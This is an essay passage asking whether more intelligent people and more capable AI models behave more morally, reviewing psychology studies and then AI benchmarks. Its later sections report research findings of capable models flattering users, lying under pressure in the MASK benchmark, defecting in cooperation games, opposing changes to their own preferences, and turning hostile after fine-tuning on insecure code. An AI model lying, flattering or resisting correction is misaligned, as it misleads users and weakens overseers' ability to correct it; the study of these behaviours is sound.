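People were more likely to read the gun data correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The difference was 25 percentage points among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly, and 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly. So political bias seemed to be greater among people who were better with numbers.

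Kahan and colleagues think this happened because numerate people are selective about when they do the arithmetic. A supporter of gun control who glances at the table above sees an answer she dislikes, so she checks it and finds the mistake. An opponent who is just as good at arithmetic sees an answer he likes and stops. Kahan and colleagues add that stopping may serve his interests, because his opinion about guns has almost no effect on the crime rate, but he could lose friends over an unpopular one.

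If this is right, the numerate opponent can examine the argument properly, but his loyalties determine whether he does. Greater ability would then widen disagreements between people with different loyalties, which would count against the convergence argument.

However, the evidence wasn't very precise. The extra bias among numerate people was estimated at 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. And most attempts to repeat the result have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) cites one independent team that found the same pattern, in Australia, six papers that didn't, and three with mixed results. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that people were biased, but that numerate people weren't more so. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker,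 Patel and colleagues, 2020) also found that political bias didn't depend on numerical skill.

In emails that appear in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected to some of these claims, arguing that studies with too few participants or significantly different designs couldn't show that his result had failed to replicate. His objection is reasonable, because a small study may easily miss a real effect, especially one that depends on comparing numerate people on one side with less numerate people on both.

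To answer it, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 Americans from a panel that one of the original researchers had confirmed was representative enough of the national population. Each participant saw data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the same numbers as in the original experiment. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them.

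On gun control alone, the pattern was reversed. The less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when they liked the answer, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. That difference could be due to chance, since only about 470 people saw each topic. But the results across all five topics are good evidence that numerate people are no more biased than others, and that they are more often right about both welcome and unwelcome facts.

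Even the ordinary political bias doesn't always appear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people shown similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

The difficulty of the arithmetic seems to matter more. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave 974 British residents data about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increases support for extremism. People tended to get the answer that fitted their ideology, and instructions on how to do the calculation helped only slightly. In a second experiment, they added the percentages to the table, and the bias fell substantially. People may rely on what they already believe when the calculation is hard, and on the data when it is easy. If so, more intelligent people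 should make fewer of these mistakes, because they find more calculations easy. But supplying percentages would not help with a problem like the accountant's promise.

### More arguments for the same side

People also favour their own side when no numbers are involved. They criticise a study more harshly if they dislike its conclusion, and they think of more reasons for their own opinion than against it. Psychologists call this myside bias.

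Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, review research on whether more intelligent people show less myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and produce arguments in ways that favor one's existing opinions. In one study, participants judged the quality of experiments that supported or contradicted their opinions. Those with greater verbal ability were just as inclined as others to find fault with experiments that contradicted their opinions. In another, participants produced arguments on questions such as whether people should be allowed to sell their organs, and again showed a substantial bias. Stanovich, West and Toplak conclude from many such studies that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

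Like myside bias, several other common errors, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem, according to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*. But much of this evidence comes from university students, who differ less in intelligence than the whole population does, so a modest relationship may have gone undetected.

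According to step 4 of the convergence argument, a more intelligent reasoner generates more arguments, so more depends on how it selects them. The first half of that claim is supported by a 1991 publication by the psychologist David Perkins and colleagues, who found that people with higher IQs produced more arguments for their own side of an issue, but not more for the other side. Perkins concluded that people use their intelligence to strengthen their own case rather than to explore the whole question.

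Suppose one slaveholder can think of six arguments for slavery and two against, and his cleverer neighbour can think of twelve for and four against. The two men are equally one-sided, since three-quarters of each man's arguments favour slavery. But if a critic refutes five of each man's arguments for slavery, the first man has one left and his neighbour has seven. The neighbour is therefore less likely to change his mind and more likely to persuade other people. John C. Calhoun, one of the ablest debaters in the history of the US Senate, spent much of his career defending slavery and called it "a positive good".

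So having more arguments makes good values more useful and bad values harder to change. The neighbour needs better values than the less clever man because his mistakes do more damage, but having more arguments doesn't give him those values. His four arguments against slavery, twice as many as the less clever man has, could still change his mind if he took them seriously. Whether he does depends on something that intelligence tests apparently don't measure.

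### Generosity, honesty and crime

Conduct is harder to measure than reasoning because people have many chances to misbehave when no researcher is watching, but public records can help. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) uses Swedish administrative data on 1.2 million people to compare their cognitive test scores with what they did for others.

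According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), people who scored one standard deviation higher on military tests (15 points on the usual IQ scale) were 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. If 20% of people with average scores gave to charity, for example, we would expect 28% of those who scored one standard deviation higher to do so. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* reports similar results for women, except that the result for cars wasn't statistically significant.

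Intelligent people tend to have more money and education, and often come from families that encourage giving. These factors might explain the link between intelligence and giving to charity. Elinder and Erixson adjusted for things like income and education, and most of the link remained. They also compared twins. If the twin with the higher intelligence score is more likely to give, the family's wealth or neighbourhood can't explain the difference, because both twins grew up with them.

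This is the best evidence that more intelligent people behave better, but Uppsala University goes too far in saying that intelligence has a "direct and profound impact". Twins can differ in other ways, such as illness or the friends they make, and these might affect both their test scores and their generosity. Some of the three measures also reflect morality better than others. A landlord who votes to weaken his tenants' rights still counts as a voter, and someone may buy an electric car because it is cheap to run. Giving to charity is the most clearly moral of the three, and it has the strongest connection with intelligence.

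Laboratory studies of giving are less consistent. Many use the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger, who has no say. *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection* (Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara, 2015) describes a study in which students with higher scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, gave more, but students with higher university grades gave less. Two earlier studies had also found that better performance went with less giving. Grades and test scores both partly reflect intelligence, so it is hard to conclude much from these results.

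Results on honesty depend on what people can gain by cheating. According to the Paulhus Lab, a psychology research group in Canada, a 2015 meta-analysis by Paulhus and Dubois found that students with lower cognitive ability cheated more in every study that measured actual behaviour. But weak students have more to gain from cheating. A student who already knows the answers would gain nothing by copying, even if she had no objection to it. The lab also found that badly prepared students were more likely to cheat.

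Other tests give everyone the same temptation. In a die-roll experiment, each person rolls a die in private and receives more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody knows who lied, but an honest group should report an average of about 3.5, so a higher average shows how much lying there was. *Is there a link between intelligence and lying?* (2023), which used this method among others, found limited evidence that more intelligent people lie more when a charity gets the money. They may just be quick to see that a lie can do some good. Keller and Kiss (2024) ran two large surveys of Hungarian schoolchildren in which cheating could earn a reward, and found no consistent relationship between dishonesty and any of eight characteristics, including cognitive ability, school grades and altruism.

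Criminals tend to score lower on cognitive tests. *Analysis of the intelligence quotient and its contribution to reactive violence*, a meta-analysis of 131 studies with about 33,000 participants, found a correlation of −0.10 between IQ and impulsive violence in response to provocation, which means that IQ predicts only about 1% of the differences in such violence. The violent participants averaged about 95 and the others about 103, which suggests a somewhat stronger relationship, though still with many exceptions.

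Griffith, Nowalis and Monroe-Gulick (2024), in *Executive Functioning and Offending Behavior*, examined executive functioning, which includes planning ahead and resisting impulses. In 37 studies, people who had been in trouble with the law scored 0.55 standard deviations lower on average than people who hadn't. That puts the average offender below about 71% of the comparison group. The results varied widely between studies, so this average may not apply to any particular kind of offender.

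Poverty, bad schools, head injuries and heavy drinking can lower people's intelligence test scores and make them more likely to commit crimes. The police also catch some offenders more easily than others. Suppose two groups of equal size each commit 100 crimes, and the police solve 20 of those committed by the less intelligent group and 10 of those committed by the more intelligent one. The records will show twice as many crimes by the less intelligent group, although the groups behaved equally badly. We would expect planning and self-control to help people avoid impulsive violence. But the accountant's colleague needs both to make his false claims, so we can learn little about people like him from studies of people who lose their tempers.

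*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* combined 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between intelligence and narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). So there is no general tendency for intelligent people to have nastier personalities, or for less intelligent people to make up for their disadvantage by manipulating others. If intelligence made people much kinder, we would expect these traits to be rarer among intelligent people, and they don't seem to be.

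### Ethicists and their students

Professional ethicists spend their working lives on moral arguments, so they should behave unusually well if skill at moral reasoning improves conduct. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a 2014 study that compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked more than 500 American professors about voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with their mothers, eating meat and other matters. They checked some of the answers, for example against voting records and by sending emails that seemed to come from students.

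The ethicists behaved much like everybody else. They voted about as often and answered about as many of the emails. The clearest difference was in their opinions about meat. About 60% of the ethicists thought it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of professors outside philosophy, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

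Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. The ethicists again behaved no better on most issues. Meat was an exception, because this time the ethicists both disapproved of it more and said they ate less of it.

These studies compare academics, who are presumably all quite intelligent, with one another, so they are evidence about training in ethics rather than about intelligence. Some people may also go into ethics because they find it hard to behave well, and might have behaved worse in another job. Schwitzgebel has suggested a less flattering explanation, that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them rather than to be good. On this view, an ethicist who discovers that everyone is doing something wrong can keep doing it without being worse than their peers.

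An experiment with students is more encouraging. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, this fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

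A later study by the same team, with 730 students, found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%. This is fairly strong evidence that an ethics class can change behaviour, because the receipts record what students bought, not what they reported buying, and the control group's purchases didn't change. But the researchers couldn't tell which part of the class was responsible. The argument may have persuaded students, or they may have noticed in the discussion that their classmates disapproved of meat.

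The results for the students and the ethicists may be consistent. Most of the students had probably never thought much about the question, so the class drew their attention to something new, as the argument about Carla's own need for insulin did for someone judging Hal. The ethicists had known the arguments for years and had already decided how much to let them affect what they ate. The class changed which considerations the students examined without making them more intelligent.

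### Did better reasoning widen moral concern?

Some people think that history provides better evidence of convergence than comparisons between individuals. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argued that reasoning has gradually led people to care about more and more others. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who live together have to justify their conduct to one another.
2. "It's good for me" won't persuade anybody else, so they have to give reasons that others could accept too.
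3. Someone who reasons like this comes to see that her own interests matter no more than her neighbours' do.
4. She then has no good reason to stop at her neighbours, because foreigners have interests as well, and so do animals.

Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because once we step on, we may have to travel further than we meant to. A person who learns to count so she can keep track of her goats may end up proving theorems about prime numbers. Similarly, someone who starts giving reasons to win an argument with her neighbours may end up becoming a vegetarian.

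The second step is the hardest to defend. People need to give reasons only to those whose agreement they want. Slaveholders justified themselves to each other, to voters and to God, but they rarely thought they owed their slaves an explanation. Reasoning may well lead people to care about more outsiders once they accept that outsiders deserve a justification, but it doesn't seem to force them to accept that.

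In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries, as governments gave up judicial torture, slavery and cruel executions. He also pointed to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ test scores of about three points a decade during the twentieth century. The largest gains were in abstract reasoning. Pinker suggested that people who are used to thinking about hypothetical situations find it easier to ask how they would feel in someone else's place, and that this helps explain why attitudes to women, racial minorities and gay people improved.

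Research on individuals gives some support to the idea that more intelligent people are morally better. Ian Deary and colleagues found in 2008 that British children who did better on intelligence tests at age ten had more tolerant attitudes to race and working women when they were thirty.

But it is hard to show that better reasoning caused the historical trend. Many of Pinker's examples came before the rise in test scores he uses to explain them. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, almost a century before the first intelligence test. The rise may also come largely from schooling and practice with abstract puzzles, rather than from an increase in general intelligence. And scores were already rising between 1914 and 1945, when Europeans killed one another in greater numbers than ever before.

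Several other things changed over the same period. Courts became better at settling disputes, trade gave people a reason not to kill foreigners, and people became richer and less likely to die young. Pinker accepts that some of these changes mattered. We can't rerun the nineteenth century with the same courts and trade but worse reasoning to see how much the reasoning mattered. As Forethought points out, much progress also came from protests and strikes by the people who were suffering. Their opponents may have given way because they were losing, and only found the arguments convincing afterwards.

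Intelligence has also helped people do terrible things. Of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews, eight had doctorates. Singer and Pinker could rightly reply that a tendency allows for exceptions, but these men used their training in law and administration to make the killing more efficient.

The treatment of animals is awkward for Singer's and Pinker's view that reasoning widens the circle of moral concern, because the arguments for including animals have spread much faster than behaviour has changed. Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, and many philosophers now think factory farming is seriously wrong. Yet people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, several times as many as in the 1970s.

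Britain was becoming more tolerant while the children in Deary's study were growing up, so even the link between childhood intelligence and tolerance may exist because clever children picked up the new attitudes sooner. If so, they resemble the quick learner in Gigerenzer's corrupt firm, and in a slaveholding town they would have been among the first to accept the arguments for slavery.

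## Do AI models behave better as they become more capable?

Researchers can compare AI models in ways that would be impossible with people. They can ask dozens of models, some thousands of times as large as others, the same question repeatedly without any model remembering its earlier answers. They can also switch some models' step-by-step reasoning on or off while keeping everything else the same.

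But developers also train their models to behave well, which makes the results hard to interpret. Once a language model has learned to predict text, they reward it for answers that people find helpful and harmless. The richest companies can afford more of both kinds of training, so if the most capable models behave best, the cause may be the rewards rather than the capability. Rewards can also make behavior worse, since a model rewarded for pleasing users may learn to flatter them. The ideal experiment would give models of different capability the same moral training, but most studies compare finished products.

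### A test of knowledge and a test of conduct

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many AI safety tests really measured capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on 12 tests of mathematics, medicine, common sense and similar subjects. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test, and reported the correlations as percentages from −100% to 100%.

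Three of the safety tests were about ethics. In ETHICS, a model reads about everyday situations and has to judge them by ordinary moral standards, for example by deciding whether someone's behaviour was clearly wrong. In MACHIAVELLI, it plays the main character in text adventure games, and the test measures how much power it seeks, how much harm it does and how well it plays. The sycophancy test checks whether a model repeats the answer its user seems to prefer. On all three, a higher score meant a safer model.

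| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Conduct in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the urge to agree with the user | −66.8% |

The more capable models knew more about ethics, but they behaved no better in the games and flattered their users more. The correlation between capability and knowledge of ethics is about as high as the one between SAT and ACT math scores, which measure nearly the same thing.

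The MACHIAVELLI correlation of −50% counts against the convergence claim, because the more capable models tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues call this correlation low, though it isn't especially weak. They were worried about developers passing off greater capability as greater safety, which a negative correlation doesn't let them do. However, the differences in conduct were small, and all these models are now long out of date.

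Ren and colleagues also mention the argument that smarter AI systems will be more moral because intelligent people tend to cooperate more. They give it as an example of the intuitive reasoning they think researchers should replace with measurements.

### Do larger models judge more as people do?

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of language models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The largest model was about 3,700 times the size of the smallest. The scenarios vary in nine ways, such as the characters' ages, their number and whether they are crossing legally.

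For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much changing it altered a model's choices. If a model spares a pedestrian 40% of the time when he is old and 75% of the time when he is young, for example, age gets a value of 0.35. The distance between a model's nine values (*m*) and those of people (*h*) is

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

This distance shrank as models grew, but slowly. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to human judgments, and at that rate a model would have to be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among small models.

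Heylighen cites this result when he says that models seem to become better at moral reasoning as they become better at reasoning in general. But the result measures agreement with the average person, who may be wrong. People in the original experiment tended to spare executives over the homeless, and a model that picked up this preference would score higher without having better morals. Takemoto controlled for each model's family and release date, but not for how much moral training it had received.

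*MoReBench* (2025) examines how models reason rather than what they choose. For 1,000 dilemmas, experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria, such as whether a model identifies everyone affected and explains how it weighs their interests. A second model then checked which criteria the first model's written reasoning met.

Among 14 leading models, these scores had almost no relationship with scores in mathematics, programming or general knowledge, or with how much users liked the models (correlations from about −0.25 to 0.22). On average, the models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, which developers specifically train models to do, but only 48% of those for weighing considerations against each other.

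These results don't contradict Takemoto's. All 14 models were fairly capable, and with so few models, a moderate correlation could easily be missed. The scoring may also have favoured models that write more. In the five families with models of different sizes, the largest model never scored highest, but after the researchers corrected for length, it scored highest in four.

### Honesty under pressure

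A model that gets a fact wrong may just be ignorant, so Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from knowledge in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked each model neutral questions, such as what the American poverty rate was in a particular year, to find out what it treated as true. They also gave it tasks in which a false answer would be useful, such as writing a misleading press statement. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answers.

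Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but also to lie more often (a correlation of −60% with honesty).

The second figure may exaggerate the problem, because a model that doesn't know the poverty rate can't lie about it. Suppose a small model gives consistent neutral answers to half the questions and contradicts those answers 60% of the time, so it lies on 30% of all the questions. A larger model gives consistent answers to 90% of the questions and contradicts them 40% of the time, so it lies on 36%. The larger model gets a worse honesty score even though it is less likely to misreport what it knows.

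Even so, these results are no evidence that capability makes models honest. Lying rates varied widely between developers, from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues think the better scores probably come from developers' design decisions and later training, not from capability alone.

### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models that answer immediately with models that reason first. One of their tests was a public goods game, in which four players each decide whether to put their points into a common pot that the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them.

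If each player starts with 100 points and everyone contributes, they all finish with 200. But a player gets back only half a point for each point she puts in. If she keeps her 100 while the other three contribute, she finishes with 250.

The table shows how often the models cooperated in 100 trials of this game and 100 of a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each pair is for the model without explicit reasoning and the second is for the one with it.

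| Models | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 96, 20 | 95, 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 100, 2 | 96, 3 |
| V3 and R1 (DeepSeek) | 23, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 99, 93 | 100, 96 |

The reasoning models may have been better at working out that a player earns more by not cooperating in a single game. But o1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them. The Claude comparison comes closer to changing only the reasoning, and cooperation hardly fell there.

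Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason in steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. This is better evidence that reasoning can make a model more selfish, though the prompts may have contributed. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they included ensuring its own interests.

Reasoning didn't help groups of models over ten rounds either. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than GPT-4o players by taking advantage of their contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

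Proto and colleagues found the opposite among students, whose higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate. But the students knew they would probably play another round with the same partner, whereas Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. If o1 treated every round as the last, it had no selfish reason to cooperate.

### Consistent preferences and good ones

If greater capability led models towards the right values, we would expect their preferences to become more consistent and more alike. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that both happen. They asked 23 models to choose which outcome they would prefer in pairs drawn from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property.

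A model is inconsistent if it chooses a parrot over a kitten, a kitten over a goldfish, and a goldfish over a parrot. Such cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and made up less than 1% of cases in the largest models. More capable models also made more similar choices, even when the models came from different developers.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much the same text. If so, they may also share that text's errors. Consistent preferences can also be terrible, as Gibbard's consistent Caligula shows. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

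That last result may be weak evidence of how GPT-4o would act. It had to choose one of two options, so it couldn't answer that the lives were equally valuable. If asked directly, it may deny favouring any nationality. But when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time, so their rankings predict at least some of their other answers.

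One finding supports convergence. More capable models were generally more averse to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, although there were exceptions. They were also more opposed to changes to their own preferences. That opposition would be reassuring if we knew their preferences were good, but it could make bad preferences harder to correct.

### How firm is the default?

Heylighen expects language models to give ethical answers by default, because they learn from people who mostly follow ethical norms. An experiment published in 2025 by Jan Betley and colleagues suggests this default is easy to disrupt.

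Researchers took models that already behaved well, including GPT-4o, and trained them on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure programs, without mentioning the security flaws. The models then began to behave badly on other subjects too. The retrained GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

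*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of this effect, notes that it didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. A teacher who shows a class flawed code is being helpful, unlike someone who slips it into a customer's program. The models seem to have learned something about what kind of assistant they were imitating, as well as how to write bad code.

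The effect also occurs in models trained by reward rather than by copying examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took a version of the reasoning model o3-mini without the usual training to refuse harmful requests and rewarded it for writing insecure code. Afterwards, both its written reasoning and its answers showed signs of bad intentions.

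These results partly support Heylighen. If a model's skills and values were completely separate, training it to write bad code wouldn't affect its answers about other things. But he thinks the connection between skills and values keeps models ethical, and here it let a small amount of bad training affect the model's behavior more widely. Human writing describes villains as well as decent people, and a little training can apparently push a model from imitating decent people towards imitating villains. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

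Heylighen also points out that developers watch models more closely than anyone watches people, and can retrain a model that keeps making the same mistake. This is a good reason for some optimism, but good behaviour produced by monitoring and retraining depends on the developers' values, not on the model's intelligence.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments are much weaker than the best ones available in 2026, which can carry out long tasks as agents with little supervision. Agents have more opportunities to do harm, and a skilled one may do more harm because its attempts succeed. A weaker model that starts just as many attacks but fails does less harm without being better behaved.

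Developers sometimes report that their newer models behave better. In the system card (the report accompanying a release) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic called it its best-aligned model so far, meaning roughly the one that most reliably behaved as intended. It was also among the most capable. But Anthropic had trained it to behave well, so we can't tell how much its capability contributed to its good behavior.

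Incident reports are a poor guide to how often models misbehave, because nobody reports the tasks that go well. Suppose an old model oversteps its instructions once in 1,000 tasks and a new one does so once in 10,000, but people give the new one 50 times as many tasks. The new model will cause five times as many incidents even though it is ten times as reliable.
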